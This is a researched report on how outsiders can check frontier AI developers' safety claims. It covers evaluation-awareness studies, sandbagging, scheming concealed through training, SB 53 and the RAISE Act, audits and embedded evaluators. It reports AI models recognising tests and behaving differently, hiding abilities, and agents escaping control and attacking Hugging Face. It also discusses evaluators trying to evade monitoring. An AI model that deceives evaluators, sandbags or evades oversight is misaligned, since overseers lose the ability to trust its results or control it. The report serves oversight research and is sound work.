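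In this selection, readers can check only clauses about publication for themselves, and the clauses that bear most directly on a catastrophe are near the bottom. An outside opinion is still useful on matters of judgement, but for a different reason than with records. An outsider may know no more than the company's own experts about how much risk is too much, but has less to lose by saying the risk is too high.

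### Models that recognise a test

Most evidence about a model comes from tests, and testers assume that the model will behave the same way when people use it. That assumption fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation arose from a genuine need. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that worked well on one could fail on another. They then calculated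 how often each model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models.

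The ranking is less secure than the overall finding. Transcripts that Claude models had written looked more like real use to every model that judged them, and the identity of the writer explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores on real conversations. Li and colleagues also told the models to look for tests, which makes tests easier to spot, and therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. But this holds only if the models answered honestly, which the researchers point out nobody has tested. A model that hid its abilities in other tests could also hide its ability to recognize a test.

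Reading a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested is a poor substitute for examining its internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, telling it in one that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and recorded how its internal activity differed. They then used that difference to sort real users' prompts from benchmark questions. At each model's best layer, this method scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's 3,000 answers to an honesty benchmark showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the internal signal and the written remarks was always below 0.19.

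Models may register a test without mentioning it. Alternatively, the internal signal may pick up something else, such as the style of benchmark questions, since for most of the models it predicted the remarks no better than a random direction. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who finds no remarks about testing in a model's output has learned little about whether the model recognised the test.

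Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more contested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models behaved worse in covert ways when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and better when researchers strengthened it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model behaves much the same whether or not it says it is being tested. The same paper cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. These results can all be true, because what a model writes may be a weak guide to what it has registered. Changes to its internal activity could therefore affect its behaviour even where its remarks don't predict that behaviour.

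Developers discount some of their own results because models can recognize tests. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail or attempt murder, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behavior in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models. The same month, it found significant rates of test awareness in another model, Mythos 5, which did not always state that awareness. Outside evaluators face the same problem. Heidari and colleagues describe one that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

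Insiders have an advantage in checking whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. Companies can make the same adjustment to their own models. Outside evaluators usually cannot, because they can send questions to a closed model but not reach its internals. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that outside evaluators currently lack both the time and the access to test for this rigorously. Because Hua and colleagues trained the behaviour into their model, their result does not prove that the method works, even for insiders, on a model that learned to recognise tests by itself.

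### Proving that a capability is absent

A tester can show that a model is capable of something dangerous simply by getting it to do it. Showing that it isn't capable is much harder, because a failed attempt may reflect the tester's limits rather than the model's. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. OpenAI largely agrees, and its framework treats any single attempt to draw out a model's full abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users keep finding better techniques.

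Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out the reasoning behind a developer's claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers list the ways the model could cause harm, design simpler tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do the simpler tasks. If it fails, they infer that it could not do the dangerous tasks either. This inference assumes that the testers have thought of every important route to harm, that no model can do a dangerous task without being able to do the simpler one, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

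These assumptions are easier to defend when the danger is human misuse. Testers then only have to find what malicious people could find, and the developer can give them advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. If the danger is that the model will act on its own, there is no human standard to match, because the model might take a route that no person would think of. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation for this kind of danger. OpenAI's framework says that if a model sandbags, the company will either find a way to overcome this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. If tests cannot provide upper bounds, the second option may not be available.

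Claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability is still reasonable when the model is far below the threshold. A system that cannot write a working program will not take over a data centre. Such claims are harder to support near the threshold, as with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI reached a tentative verdict on Astra on 7 August 2026. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Given suitable tools and access, it could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. OpenAI settled the question in under four weeks because its tests found the capability. If the additional tests had not found it, OpenAI would have known only that its testers had not succeeded.

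By mid-August, while the evidence was still preliminary, OpenAI was already applying its strictest security to work involving Astra, and much of that work stayed on hold until it met the new standard. A company that assumes a model has a capability until it can rule that out has less need to prove the capability is absent. However, this approach delays the company's work even when the model turns out to be harmless.

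### What training can hide

Even a very good test of a finished model comes at the end of a long development process. Apollo Research is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. Apollo argues that a finished model could scheme undetected if it avoided serious misbehaviour whenever its developers had effective oversight of its actions, and if they understood its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other circumstances. An earlier version of the same model might be less careful or easier to understand.

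Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes that it is behaving well only so that training won't change its goals. The developer adds examples of better reasoning, and the model stops making such remarks. The model may no longer have those goals, or it may only have stopped writing about them, and a test of the finished model could give the same result either way. Apollo Research warns that a developer who keeps making such corrections is in effect training the model to produce reasoning that looks innocent. Even if each correction is sensible and nobody means to hide anything, the developer gradually loses one of its main ways of noticing trouble.

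There is some evidence that important tendencies change during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later. In July 2026 Apollo and OpenAI compared versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader that sets its training rewards favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored. A tester with only the last version could have measured this preference but could not have seen that training had strengthened it.

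Heidari and colleagues could make a similar comparison from outside because the Olmo models are released with their intermediate versions. The internal difference between tests and real use was present after the first stage of training and became clearer after the second, in which the model learns from example answers. In the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9 percent after the first stage to 6.1 percent in the final reasoning version. The Olmo models are small by current standards, and closed developers rarely let outsiders study their intermediate versions.

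OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Apollo also wants third parties to examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and the record of corrections. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it intends to carry out such assessments. It is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and acknowledges that without a real case to study, nobody knows how to test for it correctly, even with perfect access. A reviewer could find out how often a developer had corrected a model's reasoning, but researchers cannot yet say how much correction is too much.

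## How far can a company's own word be relied on?

A company usually faces little consequence if a press statement turns out to be wrong. Its statements about itself deserve more weight when a named person has to answer for them, when colleagues who know the facts can read them and object, and when false statements carry a penalty. Anthropic's policy provides for the first two conditions, and California and New York have passed laws that provide for the third.

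### Checks inside the company

At Anthropic the named person is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's policy, the officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy where its wording is ambiguous, and receives reports of violations. Because an officer who has read a clause too generously may be reluctant to hear so, staff can complain instead to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect people who complain from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to suppress safety concerns.

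The board usually hears of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The one exception is when Anthropic goes ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models already pose similar risks. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The extra approval is well placed, because the temptation to reason conveniently is probably strongest there. But company staff draft the report, and directors can only weigh the information they are given.

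At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. To mislead the public, Anthropic would have to mislead these readers as well or count on their silence. But readers can't correct errors about facts that none of them know. If nobody had noticed that the weapons classifiers were off on the contractor platforms, even 200 careful readers could not have corrected the February report.

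### How SB 53 gives a framework legal force

Anthropic made all of these arrangements itself and can change them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and puts some of the same ideas into law. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heavier duties apply to large developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

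A large developer has to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, no later than its release. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, if at all. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer summarises risks from internal use separately, normally every three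 months, and only the state's Office of Emergency Services receives that summary.

A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, report a critical safety incident or comply with its own framework. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any large developer. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

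The ban on false statements does not apply to a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. An executive who sincerely denies a failure that the company never detected may therefore not have violated the ban. The requirement of reasonableness gives companies some incentive to investigate before making a statement, but courts will have to decide how thoroughly they must do so.

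The law also lets companies decide what they promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that fears liability can write a vaguer framework, as long as it still addresses the ten subjects.

Some companies now have two documents, one voluntary and one written for regulators. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so breaking the policy doesn't necessarily break the law. Someone could argue that the policy also counts as a framework under the law, because the legal definition is broad. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so falsely claiming to have followed the voluntary policy might be illegal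 even if breaking it was not.

### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

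| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
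| Protection for staff who report problems | A separate chapter, mainly for employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | No section on whistleblowers |

New York's office looks more like a regulator. It can write further reporting rules, and large developers share its running costs. They also need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact details, so it works as a registration rather than a safety licence.

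Neither law provides for inspections to check whether a company followed its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the statute's text supports this claim. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), published by Stanford Law School, similarly concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is needed. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft that would have required outside audits from 2030, giving the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them.

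### Who can safely complain

If enforcement depends partly on whistleblowers, it matters whom the law protects. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if no rule has been broken. They can take the report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with power to fix the problem. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

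Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer on a product team who finds that logging is off still has California's general employee protections, which cover reports of SB 53 violations. Those protections are weaker when the engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, and many dangers could be of that kind because companies write their own frameworks. The new chapter also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

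Nobody outside the government knows how much staff have used these channels. The Attorney General's first annual summary of their reports is not due until 2027, and it will be anonymous and aggregated.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they claim. The statute already sets out most of the companies' role, but much of the government's verification is still to come. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state also has to settle basic matters such as how detailed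 a framework must be. Few people have the expertise for this work, and they change jobs. Of the report's contributors and advisers, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the Office of Emergency Services.

The first public accusation that a company had broken California's new AI safety law came in February, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated it when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, but OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

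A second accusation, in September, is easier to assess. In the framework it published for regulators in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three for each risk. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the reports on the next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. If OpenAI assigned tiers privately, it seems to have left a required summary out of its reports, and if it assigned none, it seems not to have followed its framework. However, a court might accept the older assessments as a substitute.

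The Midas Project found the gap by comparing two sets of public documents. Such a gap would once have been only an embarrassment, but under SB 53 it may be an offence.

SB 53 worked less well for the most serious known incident of the year, the Hugging Face breach in July. The law did not cover the attack, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, calls this a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The attack fell outside the law partly because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack generally has to cause harm on a catastrophic scale. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets. New York's RAISE Act has the same definition, although the state's office may be able to widen the reporting duties. In August, OpenAI, which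 had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

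Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports from the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts use the same definition, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents at most. Some of the others may have been trivial, or OpenAI may have found them late. Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, so outsiders cannot tell. The larger figure also comes from OpenAI, so it leaves out any incidents the company hasn't noticed.

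### How companies have kept voluntary promises

The record before these laws is longer, but researchers have mostly had to judge it from what companies published. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

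A zero there means that the company had disclosed nothing that earned a point. A company with excellent security would score zero if it never discussed it, while one with weak security could score higher by publishing a detailed blog post. The low scores therefore show that most of the companies had given the public no way to tell whether the weights were protected, not that the weights were unprotected. OpenAI's first place should be read with the same caution, because a high disclosure score in 2025 didn't guarantee that the company would have in 2026 what Bonta alleges was missing.

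The main Seoul promise is simpler to track, because a company either published a framework or did not. Twenty companies had signed by early 2025, including four that joined after the summit, and twelve had published a framework by May. This count does not reflect how thorough each framework is. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the February deadline with a draft that applied only to unspecified future models. It promised a finished version within three months but took about six.

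Late reports are often hard to classify as breaches. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model, a short model card, about three weeks later. It explained that the release had been experimental. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public releases, but the promise set no deadline. Critics could therefore show that people were using the model before its safety information was available, while Google could still deny breaking its promise. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a model above the law's computing threshold.

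How a failure came to light says more about self-attestation than the number of failures does.

| What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Google's safety document on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late | Outsiders noticed that it was missing |
| OpenAI's reports lacked the risk tiers in its framework | A nonprofit compared public documents |
| Anthropic ran some tests late and others without basic techniques | Anthropic admitted it in a review of its own policy |
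| Anthropic's weapons classifiers were off on contractor platforms for eleven months | Anthropic disclosed it in a Risk Report |
| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face told OpenAI, by OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI lost control of agents in dozens of other undisclosed incidents | OpenAI acknowledged them to state investigators |

Outsiders discovered that documents were missing. Failures of conduct came out because the company chose to admit them, a victim noticed or the state asked. Anthropic's admissions deserve credit, and they make its other statements somewhat more believable. But nobody can tell from this record how many failures have stayed hidden, because it would not include those that a company never knew about or never mentioned.

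### The case for taking a company's word

Speed is one of the main advantages of self-attestation. A developer can test a model and report on it without waiting for an outsider to sign a contract and learn the system, which matters when models change every few weeks. OpenAI confirmed its tentative verdict on Astra in less than a month. Companies have been much slower with failures they weren't looking for. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from the victim days later.

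Companies also know their own systems best, which is a good reason for their staff to run most of the tests, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept. It is a weaker reason for the same staff to decide which results the public sees, because disclosure depends more on candour than on expertise.

Relying on a company's own word also saves the government money. Under SB 53, California pays for no inspectors, and legislators elsewhere have noticed. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2026) reports that by October companies were starting work on a federal self-regulatory framework announced by President Trump. But when a company's word proves unreliable, others pay for the investigation, the lawsuit and the repairs. Outside supervision doesn't have to burden taxpayers, since New York will charge its office's costs to the developers.

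The strongest argument for relying on a company's word is that test results on biological weapons or unpatched software flaws could help attackers, and every additional reader could leak them. That justifies withholding details from the public, but not from everyone outside the company. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish, provided they describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the original for five years. It also exempts the confidential summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services from public records requests. California has therefore accepted that officials can read more than the public. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, the company was keeping details from state investigators as well as from potential attackers.

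## How does an outsider check a safety framework?

State investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, and they may have to fight for documents. A reviewer invited by the company can agree with it beforehand on what to read, whom to question and what to publish. Researchers have proposed several ways to organise such a review, some better at showing whether a company follows its framework and others at judging whether the framework is adequate.

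### Compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an independent outsider assesses whether a company followed its own framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have committed to commissioning such reviews. Homewood and colleagues break the task into six decisions and suggest three sets of choices.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
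| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | The same, plus internal reports and staff interviews | All of these, plus evidence of how procedures work in practice and access to technical systems |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| Disclosure | A public statement that a review took place | The overall result in public, and a summary report for key stakeholders | The summary report in public, and detailed results for key stakeholders |
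| Effect of a failure | Nothing waits | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Staff at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are used to testing whether an organisation follows its procedures. But they would need help to judge a test for biological weapons knowledge, which is presumably why the larger packages add specialists.

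The public would learn very little from the minimalist package, because a statement that a review took place reads the same whether the reviewer found no breaches or twenty. The package could still help the company's board, provided the board received the findings.

A safety framework is written in prose, so the reviewer also needs a standard that a company can pass or fail. One option is a control framework, which turns each promise into specific measures so the reviewer can check whether each is in place. Another is a process framework, which the reviewer uses to rate how mature each process is against a target level. Using the text as it stands takes the least work, but it leaves the reviewer and the company to argue over every vague word.

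### One clause under review

Anthropic missed a three-month deadline for a round of tests by three days. This case shows what a reviewer needs to check a single clause.

The reviewer would first have to turn the clause into a control. This is difficult because Anthropic later called its own definition of the interval ambiguous. Three months might run from the start of the previous round or from its end, and a round might end with the last test or with the written report. If the reviewer let the company choose, it could pick a definition under which it passed. Suppose the reviewer settles on three months from the end of one round to the end of the next.

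A reviewer could draw on four kinds of evidence. Structural information, such as the published policy and the organisation chart, would show that the rule existed and who was responsible for it, but not the delay. Procedural information, such as an internal report with the dates of the tests, would reveal the three-day delay. Operational information, such as interviews with staff, would show that the delay happened because the teams were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. Technical information, such as the logs of the test runs, would let the reviewer confirm the dates without relying on anyone's account.

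The company fails when judged against the control. It might do better under a process framework, since a team that notices a missed deadline and can explain it has a fairly mature process. Under the comprehensive package, a release would wait only if the testing deadline counted as a key area. Details would go to the board and a summary to the public.

The same records show another breach. Anthropic's old policy called for tests with a sixfold safety margin, to allow for further scaling before the next round. The company's tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that margin, and it said that existing techniques could not predict it with confidence. A compliance reviewer would have had to record a failure against a rule that nobody knew how to follow properly. The reviewer could not have judged whether the rough predictions Anthropic used instead were good enough, because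 Homewood and colleagues leave that question to a separate adequacy review.

A review can change how staff behave before it finds anything. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and other work suggesting that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Homewood and colleagues also warn that staff may censor themselves. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the reviewer can promise confidentiality.

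Giving outside reviewers access also creates security risks. One study cited by Homewood and colleagues found 247 third-party security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data that Capital One had stored there. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging every file they open and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. These precautions are routine in other industries, but each one slows the reviewer down.

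### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same verdict on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues described this level in January 2026 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. It offers little protection against a company that supplies false or carefully selected information.

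AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. An auditor with internal records could catch a public claim that those records contradict. If the company had falsified the records too, the auditor might well miss the false claim.

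At AAL-3 the auditor would take still fewer of the company's assurances for granted. An auditor could rule out deception serious enough to affect the conclusions only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level technically or organisationally feasible yet, so they propose research and early trials rather than immediate use. The difficulty is that an auditor who reads logs has to trust whoever decided what to log, whereas ruling out deception requires evidence that the company could not have shaped.

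The wider scope of the higher levels guards against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model might pass every test while the company runs a less protected copy for its own researchers. An audit of the whole company would look at the computing hardware and how managers make decisions as well as the models.

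The timing of an audit matters as much as its scope. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to expire automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so thorough periodic reviews are enough for them. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and software should continuously monitor whatever changes daily, such as how the model behaves for customers.

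These audits would check both whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The auditor would compare the company's practices with its own policies, regulations and the industry's best practice, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could still do badly. Best practice may itself be too low a standard, since a company that adopted every leading practice would have earned only about half the marks in the 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks.

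### Testing a safety case claim by claim

An outsider can also start from the developer's argument that a model is safe and check each claim in it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published in September 2026, Apollo Research proposes assessments organised around claims and reported publicly. The next day, Apollo extended the idea to scheming, arguing that evaluators need deep and persistent access to verify a developer's claims about it. OpenAI similarly considers reports on individual tests most useful when they specify which claim each test was designed to examine.

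Anthropic's August Risk Report shows what an assessor would have to work with. The third of its eight claims about misalignment is that severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
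- The specific training these models went through is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

None of the four is enough to support "very unlikely" by itself, so an assessor has to examine each one and then ask whether they are independent, because the conclusion depends on how they combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 1 in 5 chance that a model is misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader then sees two pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the two are independent, the odds of misalignment fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5 percent. But if both come from tests that the model could have recognised, the second may only repeat the first, which would leave the odds at 1 to 16, or about 6 percent. An assessor who approved the two pieces separately would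 have missed this roughly fourfold difference in risk.

This method mainly assesses adequacy, because the claims concern the risk itself. It also helps locate disagreements. An assessor can accept seven claims, reject the eighth and explain what would have to change, which is more useful to a developer than a general verdict of "not convinced".

The main weakness of checking a list of claims is that the developer usually writes the list. Anthropic's seventh claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient. An assessor can disprove that by finding a route to harm that the company overlooked, but failing to find one does not prove the claim. It also matters which stage of development the claims cover. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A safety case about the finished model would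 have left out that danger, even if all eight of its claims were sound.

According to Apollo Research, outsiders can examine a training run by analysing it themselves or by verifying the developer's claims about it. Verification should take less time, but outsiders who do their own analysis depend less on the developer's idea of what to look for.

### Seven questions about embedded evaluators

All these methods work better when the outsider can see the systems as well as documents about them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers how to give evaluators access close to an employee's, normally in the developer's offices. The paper, led by researchers at GovAI, concentrates on the risks of AI that developers use internally, including agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). It sets out seven questions that a developer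 and an evaluator have to settle.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work, and reasons for any refusal |
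| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously, with flexible periodic reviews until that is feasible |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights, security rules, the evaluator's independence, and legal protections | Agree on all of them in advance |
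| What do the parties publish? | Nothing, a statement that it happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, an oversight body, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government if these fail |

The case for giving evaluators inside access is strongest for monitoring. A document can describe software that flags suspicious behaviour by an agent, but an evaluator also needs to know whether the software covers the activity that matters, whether it catches bad behaviour and whether anyone reads the flags. With access to the live system, an evaluator can try to evade the monitoring, as METR did in a first trial at Anthropic in March 2026. This tests both adherence (whether the monitoring runs as described) and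 adequacy (whether an agent could evade it).

Embedded evaluators can also follow up on surprises. If they notice something odd that a compliance reviewer's fixed list of controls doesn't cover, they can ask the person at the next desk about it.

Developers have reasons to hesitate, because evaluators may see trade secrets unrelated to their work, find misconduct that leads to lawsuits, and take up the time of busy staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, separating them from unrelated operations, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before joining a rival. They would let the developer redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and would have the evaluator state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. Some of these protections make the check less independent. For example, if the developer keeps evaluators away from "unrelated"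 operations, they have to rely on the developer to decide what is unrelated.

Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish a reply that lists which recommendations it will adopt and how it plans to do so, and later to report its progress. This would turn an evaluator's private concern into a public commitment that others could check.

### Anthropic's two outside checks

Anthropic's chief executive has promised to host embedded evaluators, but the company's current policy does not mention them. It provides for two other checks.

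The first is the review of procedural compliance, which Anthropic commissions from a third party about once a year. It covers the policy's "main procedural commitments", though the policy does not specify which commitments those are. A reviewer could confirm, for example, that 200 employees received the unredacted Risk Report and that the board got its quarterly updates on reported breaches. Of the six decisions that Homewood and colleagues list, the policy specifies only the timing and, loosely, the standard. It does not specify who reviews, what they see, what they publish or what happens if the company fails.

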